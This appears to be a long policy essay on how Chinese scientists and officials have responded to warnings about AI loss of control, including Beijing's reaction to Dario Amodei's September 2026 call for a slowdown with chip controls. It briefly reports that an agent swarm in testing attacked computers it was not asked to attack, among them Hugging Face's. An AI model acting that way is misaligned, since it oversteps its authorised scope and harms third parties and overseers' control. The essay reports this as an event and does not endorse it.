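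Three other scientists and scholars have been prominent in these contacts. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy expert, advises China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee for AI governance. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the technology company Baidu and the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua.

Chinese scientists collaborated more often with foreigners in 2023. In May, Zeng and other Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In an October paper, Yao and Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua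 Bengio in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. China signed the Bletchley declaration in November, although Sheehan points out that it also feared being excluded from international rule-making.

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety that October. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents these meetings as a successor to Pugwash. The first was held in Oxford, and later ones were held in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the dialogues' first three statements.

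Participants at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 recommended red lines for developers of frontier AI. The head of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, was one of the signatories. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments announced in Seoul. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced Zhipu, but the company may also have wanted to look trustworthy to foreign customers.

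These scientists only partly fit Haas's definition. They want to prevent a catastrophe and broadly agree on what governments should do, but they disagree about timing. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who has written about the danger, called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility at the same conference where Yao spoke of elimination. There is also no settled standard of evidence, as the cautious grading by Uuk and colleagues showed. These disagreements need not prevent the scientists from having influence. Adler describes the American arms control experts as several factions that united against common rivals.

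By April 2026 the dialogues emphasized misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the London statement, which warns mainly that criminals and terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories expected that within a year groups with minimal resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states. They wanted a legal agreement requiring tests and delayed release for the most dangerous models, and mentioned loss of control near the end as a later risk.

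Hacking was the most immediate danger that spring, so the change may simply reflect events. But it also brought the scientists closer to what security officials already feared. Five months later, China's state security minister listed six risks. AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure came second, and loss of control was not on the list. If scientists win support by talking about hackers, the government may act on their advice and still do little about loss of control.

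### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Some Chinese experts wanted an AI safety institute like the British and American ones. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one.

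The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and research institutes under the industry ministry, so nobody had to choose a winner among the competitors. Its best-known champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who wrote that it had government support and who played the same role as the patron in the missile case.

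There is good reason to suspect that the association exists mainly for a foreign audience. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget. It didn't test models, and its website was only in English. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely because China wanted a place in international discussions.

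However, the founders asked for more than was necessary to get that place. In their launch document, they call for warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and the Paris summit barely covered the subject. An association designed only to please other governments would have had little reason to bring up human extinction there, though it may have hoped to impress foreign safety researchers.

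Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also evaluate models in China, in some cases for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments, and 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments are voluntary, but they show a foreign idea entering Chinese practice without a treaty.

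That work continued into late 2026. In October, Hu Naying, who works at one of the association's member institutes, called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release. The institutes may therefore matter more than the association.

### Four Western essays in Chinese media

Ideas can also cross borders without meetings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

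| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles and posts |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | The United States and China race towards superintelligence | More than 20 |
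| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings severe risks, and people can defend against them | More than 20 |

About 85% of the articles and posts summarised an essay without taking a position on it. Many treated the danger as urgent. A user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

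Chinese writers rarely answered the essays' hostility towards China with hostility towards America. All four essays discuss competition between the two countries to some degree, but only 43% of the Chinese articles mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60% for articles on "AI 2027" and 18% for those on Amodei's essay, which calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the party. A recruitment firm replaced the reference to the party with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes such changes to editors and contributors, on the grounds that the originals are freely accessible in China.

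The cuts may have made the warnings more persuasive by removing a reason to distrust Amodei. He supports American controls on chip exports to China, and a Chinese reader who knew this might suspect him of protecting his company's lead, as people in India suspected American motives.

The study doesn't show that these readers agreed with the essays. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably had more than a million readers in China, but the country has over a billion internet users. Some may have read for other reasons, since a second wave of articles about Aschenbrenner's essay followed his hedge fund's high returns. Only one state news outlet and one state-backed think tank covered any of the essays. The study was written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is part of the AI safety community and would like such essays to have influence.

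### Which came first?

If meetings with foreigners created Chinese concern, the concern should have followed the meetings.

| Date | Inside China | Contacts with foreign scientists and governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang Tiejun, later head of the Beijing Academy of AI, writes about machines that surpass people | |
| 2021 | Gao, Huang and others publish a paper on controlling artificial general intelligence; a science ministry committee wants AI "always under human control" | |
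| 2022 | Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, says people have already lost control of simple AI | |
| March to June 2023 | Public discussion grows after the release of ChatGPT | Chinese scientists sign two open letters and meet Western researchers in Beijing |
| October and November 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the committee's wording on human control | First dialogue; Bletchley summit |
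| 2024 | Party leaders call for oversight of AI safety in July; a standards committee lists loss of control in September | Dialogues in Beijing and Venice |
| February 2025 | | The Chinese association appears in Paris |
| July 2026 | Xi calls for measures "to forestall loss of control" | |

Some concern clearly came before the dialogues. Gao, Huang and their co-authors discussed an intelligence explosion and wrote that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. The ministry committee's phrase about human control also came two years before the first dialogue. The dialogues were only just beginning when Xi's initiative repeated the phrase in October 2023, so they can hardly explain its use there.

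But concern that arose in China may still have drawn on Western ideas. The 2021 paper's ideas were already familiar from Western debates, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that that paper's classification of dangers roughly matches an earlier Western one. Yao had worked in the United States for decades, and Zhang Bo for two years. The scientists could have absorbed these ideas from books, papers and colleagues long before anyone organised a dialogue about them.

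The contacts better explain the forms Chinese concern took. The company commitments and the national association came months or a little over a year after the foreign models they followed. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should rise together along a 45-degree line. He introduced this "law" soon after the American testing organisation METR published a similar graph.

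The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an alternative explanation for the timing. It could have made Chinese scientists both more worried and more eager to meet foreigners, without either change causing the other. Elected local officials in the United States also became more worried over the same period, though most of them had presumably never attended a dialogue on AI safety.

The dates are also evidence against the suspicion that Chinese scientists express concern only for the benefit of foreign audiences. Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo have said much of what they have said about the danger in Chinese, to Chinese audiences at events in China that were not publicized abroad. They could still have other motives. Some scientists may want to join a global group of far-sighted experts, and Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

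### Did the warnings reach the leadership?

Evangelista asks whether scientists have the privileged access in China that they had in the Soviet Union. Sheehan's answer is partly reassuring, since Chinese academics fill government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than American academics, who must compete with company executives. Centralised power can make such access more valuable. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that after 1989 disarmament advocates in Moscow could promote their policies more freely but were less able to get them adopted.

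The first strong sign of concern from China's top leaders came in July 2024, when a party meeting called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The leaders listed this alongside threats to public safety such as natural disasters, unsafe food and drugs, and biological hazards. A separate section dealt with AI-generated content, so *anquan* (which can mean safety or security) probably meant more than political control here. But the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and did not explicitly mention AI escaping control. An official from Jiangsu province came closer in People's Daily by calling for research on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

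Xi's own words were clearer in July 2026, when he called in a Shanghai speech for constant improvement of measures against loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage, which is good evidence that the subject had reached his speechwriters. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, selected statements that support its hope for international cooperation, so the collection can't show how common such views are among Chinese officials.

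The speech also doesn't show who persuaded Xi, if anyone did. Gao lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, but that was three years before his paper on the danger. By July 2026, Xi could also have learned about runaway agents from the news. As in the Soviet case, historians may have to wait decades for records of what advisers told leaders in private, if they ever see them.

Chinese scientists also face a harder task than the Soviet ones did, because Brezhnev may already have considered the missile defences he gave up useless, whereas China's leaders expect AI to bring growth and power. Sheehan reports that policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Chinese scientists are therefore more likely to get safety tests and emergency plans than a limit on how powerful Chinese models may become, which is consistent with Chinese policy up to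 late 2026.

### Countries with fewer contacts

If this explanation is right, officials should discuss loss of control later and less often in countries whose scientists rarely meet the AI safety community. Russia fits this pattern, since its officials have been silent on the subject and the invasion of Ukraine has damaged its scientific ties with the West. But they could equally well be silent because Russia has no frontier AI laboratory.

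India is harder to explain this way. Many educated Indians read English, so they don't need translations of Western warnings. Indian scientists also have formal links to the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran among its contributors, along with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng. Yet the New Delhi declaration omitted loss of control. Reading the warnings and having contact with the network are evidently not enough when no powerful patron takes up the idea and leaders have other priorities.

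Such a gap between governments and other groups is common. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a 2026 international session on AI. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves.

In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear strategy, which made Pugwash unusually valuable. Chinese and American researchers have many ways to meet, so Evangelista doubts that talks between them are as valuable. A first meeting might still have a large effect in a country whose scientists have few foreign contacts. Researchers could test this by comparing what officials in a country such as Vietnam say about AI risk before and after its leading scientists join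 a dialogue.

American restrictions may test whether Chinese concern about AI depends on contact with Western researchers. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of AI, which brought Chinese and Western researchers together in 2023 and 2024, on a trade blacklist, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research with China. If meetings become rarer but Chinese scientists and officials keep working on loss of control over AI, their concern no longer depends on those contacts.

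## September 2026: Beijing's answer to a call for an AI slowdown

In September 2026 Chinese officials heard Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warn about runaway AI and demand tighter limits on Chinese computing power. He wanted the AI industry to slow down while the United States kept advanced chips out of China. Beijing's reply is a good place to look for evidence that countries behind in AI dismiss the danger because accepting it would mean losing the race.

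### The essay

In January, Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. He changed his mind over the summer and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked computers it had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

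His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with China. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, summarises the four agreements with Beijing that Amodei considered:

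- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought feasible
- tests before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the American-Soviet arms talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which he thought barely possible
- a full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon

Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He wanted the government to stop smuggling, keep Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures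 would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

The controls were part of the safety plan because Amodei thought that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed, so a larger lead would give them more time to make AI safe. A more successful plan would therefore leave China further behind.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of slowing down, but President Trump did not. On 13 September he compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they described would not happen. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he added, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump also called the campaign a conspiracy that benefited China, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*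 (2026).

Chinese commentators thought it would do the opposite. An editorial in Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. On Monday a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He called on all parties to develop AI together.

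Some coverage made the official reply sound harsher than it was. Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". But the ministry made the remark days before the essay appeared, in response to American accusations about distillation, so it probably had nothing to do with Amodei. Global Times made a mistake that flattered China. Amodei had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which compares it with other autocracies, but the newspaper reported that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities".

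### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks later. The White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By the White House's account, the two leaders had simply agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The name therefore does not show that either leader expected machines far more intelligent than people.

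Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control.

Trump then moved a little closer to Amodei's position. By the end of September, he and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomes the incident channel with China but still wants the United States to maintain its export controls.

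Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

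### What a slowdown would cost each side

A slowdown that binds everyone equally still affects countries differently, because it preserves the order they are in when it starts. A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose the slowdown lowers the probability of a catastrophe by r, and a catastrophe would do damage D to each country. Each country gives up growth worth G by slowing down. Being first is worth V, and q is the chance that China would overtake the United States if the race continued. China then gains from the slowdown if

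r × D > G + q × V

and the United States gains if

r × D + q × V > G

The term q × V is a loss for China, which gives up its chance of winning, and a benefit for the United States, which no longer risks losing. The table uses invented values (D = 1,000, G = 20 and V = 100) to show how large the drop in risk would have to be.

| Chance that China would overtake | China gains if the risk falls by more than | The United States gains if the risk falls by more than |
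|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| 30% | 5 percentage points | Gains even if there is no danger |

A country that is a close second therefore has the strongest motive to dismiss the danger. A country with no hope of winning, such as India, would give up only growth by slowing down. By the same calculation, the leader has a reason to exaggerate the danger, which is what Beijing accused Amodei of doing. His actual plan was worse for China than the slowdown in the table, because the chip controls would lower China's chance of overtaking before any joint slowdown began.

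The algebra also implies that China should be delighted if American companies slow down by themselves, because it would catch up without giving up anything. But none of the Chinese experts in the coverage welcomed that part of the plan. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, gave one possible reason in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article: "No company will actually slow down."

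### How far behind was China?

Chinese models were close behind American ones in quality. The article that Sputnik reprinted cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. It also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who judged that two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run. The 2.7% figure is hard to interpret, though, because it does not show how many months a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up. Outsiders also cannot measure the stronger models that American laboratories have built but not released.

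The gap in computing power was much wider. China had about 13% as many AI chips as the United States in late 2025, according to chip counts by Waslekar and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Anthropic also sees a substantial lead for democracies in computing power, but considers Chinese laboratories "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

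China's interest in a slowdown depends on how far it trails the United States. If its engineers can make up for a lack of chips with clever methods and distillation, it has a real chance of overtaking the United States and a strong motive to dismiss warnings. If AI increasingly does AI research, the country with more chips can run more artificial researchers, and the American lead should grow. In that case, a limit on self-improving AI, the third agreement on Amodei's list, might suit China rather well, because it would slow the growth of that lead.

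Chinese leaders can respond to the incentive without knowing which of these is true, but they must believe they can still win. Ma told Global Times that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress in AI (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He may have been saying what the newspaper wanted, but people who believe this have more to lose from a slowdown than people who think the race is over.

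### Lying and believing

An official with something to lose could accept the warning in private and deny it in public, which would be insincere denial. In motivated dismissal, the official sincerely concludes that the danger is small but would have concluded otherwise without that motive.

Psychologists have good evidence that motives can shape beliefs in this way. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argues that people search for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and adopt it only if they can put together a case that seems reasonable. In one of her experiments, people read an article saying caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while among men coffee drinking made no such difference.

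*Solution Aversion* (2014), by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, is more relevant to the dispute over Amodei's essay. Campbell and Kay showed Americans a scientific forecast of rising temperatures along with a possible remedy. When the remedy relied on the free market, 55% of Republicans agreed with the forecast. When it relied on government regulation, only 22% agreed with the same forecast. The remedy evidently affected their opinion of the forecast, though it had no bearing on whether the forecast was right. Amodei presented his forecast to Beijing with a remedy that was extremely unwelcome there.

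These experiments studied individuals, so they can't show what happens inside a government. But a ministry could come to discount the danger without any official changing their mind. If it promotes officials who already doubt the danger, its policy will look the same as if they had talked themselves into doubting it.

Insincere denial and motivated dismissal both predict that China will reject remedies that keep it behind and be readier to accept ones that bind both countries. They differ in what they predict officials will say at home. Officials who are only pretending to be calm would warn their colleagues, who need to prepare, while those who have come to believe that the danger is small would say the same thing at home as they do abroad.

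### What Beijing rejected and accepted

China rejected the remedy that would have kept it behind. Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not be a way "to lock in existing technological advantages". The incentive explanation predicts this response, but the response is only weak evidence for it, because a government would object to being cut off from advanced chips whether or not it thought AI was dangerous.

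China accepted the agreements of September and November, which bind both sides but require little of either. Neither country has to hold back a model to take part in an incident channel, and a dialogue requires only attendance. China would have to give something up under a verified limit on self-improving AI, but neither side announced an offer of that kind, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one.

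Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. The threat might work, but China's signature would then be poor evidence of what its leaders believed about AI, because they could be signing to avoid being throttled.

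Amodei modelled his speed limit on arms talks that offer a precedent for a deal between unequal rivals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers each had. The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the Americans could put more warheads on theirs, so neither country had to accept being behind in everything. A comparable deal on AI would require China to be ahead in something.

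### What officials said at home

Chinese officials showed little sign of sounding more frightened in Chinese, which is evidence against the idea that they were hiding their fear from foreigners. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his journal article on AI risks the day after Amodei's essay. He called for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", but did not mention loss of control. Meanwhile, Xi told foreigners in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September that AI must remain under human control.

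Stated concern about control was thus at least as strong in front of foreigners as in the security minister's advice to officials. That counts against insincere denial, in which leaders privately fear AI but play down the risk in public. Leaders could still be doing the reverse, sounding worried abroad to appear responsible while being calmer at home, but the warnings in Chinese from scientists and People's Daily suggest that the concern isn't only for foreign audiences. Secret papers might change these conclusions, since a government hiding its fear would also keep it out of a published journal.

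Motivated dismissal survives this test more easily than insincere denial, but partly because it is harder to detect. One sign of it would be uneven scrutiny, in which people examine the motives behind unwelcome claims but not welcome ones. The reaction in Global Times fits this pattern. In it, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and would gain from restrictions on them. The newspaper then quotes the head of Hugging Face, who says that China is winning the AI race with open models, but does not mention that his company's business depends on such models. However, an editor at a party newspaper would choose the same quotations without believing any of them, so the uneven scrutiny shows bias in the coverage and only possibly in anyone's beliefs.

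### Dong Ting on who defines the danger

A year before the dispute, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposed a theory of why such warnings meet suspicion. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) observes that scientists and officials keep agreeing at conferences that AI might threaten human survival, then go home and compete. Dong asks why, if the threat is real, the wish to survive doesn't unite them.

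Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a form of competition. The dangers of a nuclear bomb can be measured, but nobody can prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover, so each side promotes the definition that suits it. Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes their companies "essential partners in control". Europeans talk about ethics, which lets them export their experience of regulating data. Dong says China does the same, and that it challenges Western dominance when it calls AI safety a "global public good".

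Dong's article shifts the question from whether a danger is real to who benefits from it, but it doesn't dismiss the danger. Dong writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and recommends technical research and emergency plans however people define the risk. The article proposes that countries test different ways of governing AI and learn from one another, because Dong considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary. A country that trails in AI would find that conclusion convenient, since no one would have the authority to order a slowdown.

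The theory fits American companies better than it fits the American government. By the time Dong's article appeared, the Trump administration had spent months ridiculing talk of existential risk, which is hard to explain if that talk serves American power. The theory is also less convincing than it was in 2025, when people were arguing mostly about predictions. By September 2026, agents had broken into computers, and the dates and victims were known. Companies and governments could still disagree about what the break-ins meant, but the attacks had happened regardless of who was defining the risk.

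### Was it the danger or the chips?

Beijing may not have dismissed the danger. In the coverage of his reply, Guo does not say that AI agents are harmless or that Amodei's forecast is wrong. Amodei had tried to make his readers afraid of both runaway AI and a Chinese lead in AI, and "fearmongering" could refer to either. The headline in Global Times the same day was about "fearmongering over China".

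Comparing the essay with two other events helps to separate the warning from the controls.

| Event | Warning about runaway AI | Directed against Chinese AI | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton's speech in Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | No | Scientists and policymakers "nodded gravely", according to Dong |
| American agencies' accusations of distillation, September 2026 | No | Yes | The commerce ministry called them groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly |
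| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | The foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering, and Global Times of containment |

The anger accompanied the measures against China rather than the warning about AI. Hinton told a Chinese audience that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival, and his hosts responded politely. Three events are too few to settle the matter, and Hinton differs from Amodei in other ways. He had left Google in 2023, so listeners had less reason to suspect a commercial motive. Nodding at a speech also requires no action, as Dong complains.

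Some Chinese commentators did criticize the warning itself. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous" than it is, because this raises the companies' value. He still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously. Li Yong, a trade researcher, was harsher. In the article that Sputnik reprinted, he called the talk of runaway AI a story that investors tell to protect their interests. This was the closest any of the Chinese replies came to dismissing the warning, and it did not come from the government.

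Chinese writers could also use the danger as an argument. Chen Qingrui asks whether declaring a winner in the AI race would make the shared risks disappear, and answers that it clearly would not. A country in second place can gain from saying this, because if AI threatens everyone, the leader should not race ahead or shut others out. The simple incentive explanation leaves this out because it rests on the assumption that accepting a warning means accepting the remedy that comes with it.

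Speaking to the Associated Press, Asia Society analyst Lizzi Lee asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Someone who fully accepts the danger could reasonably ask the same question.

### The leader's motive

The plainest denial in the dispute came from the United States, the country in the lead. Trump said that the scenarios would not happen, while Guo complained about confrontation. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not slowing down. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for guardrails but warned that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

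In the earlier algebra, the leader should favor a slowdown if the other side slows down too, because that preserves the ranking. Trump seems to have expected that China would not, in which case the United States would be giving up its lead for nothing. Global Times expected chip controls to protect an American lead. The American side could therefore describe the proposal as a gift to China and the Chinese side could describe it as a plan to contain China, each judging it by the part it feared. Amodei had tried to satisfy both concerns about the race by limiting the slowdown to what the lead allowed, but neither government supported him.

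Distrust of the messenger was common in the United States as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think Amodei's company should set the pace for everyone else while it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Americans can have this suspicion without being behind in the race, so Beijing's suspicion is weak evidence that falling behind caused it.

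A country's incentive to dismiss AI risk thus seems to depend less on its rank than on how it expects a slowdown to change that rank. Washington could learn more about Beijing's beliefs by proposing a limit on self-improving AI that inspectors could verify in both countries, without attaching tighter chip controls. China's leaders would then have to either object to the slowdown itself or accept a limit that would slow their own laboratories.
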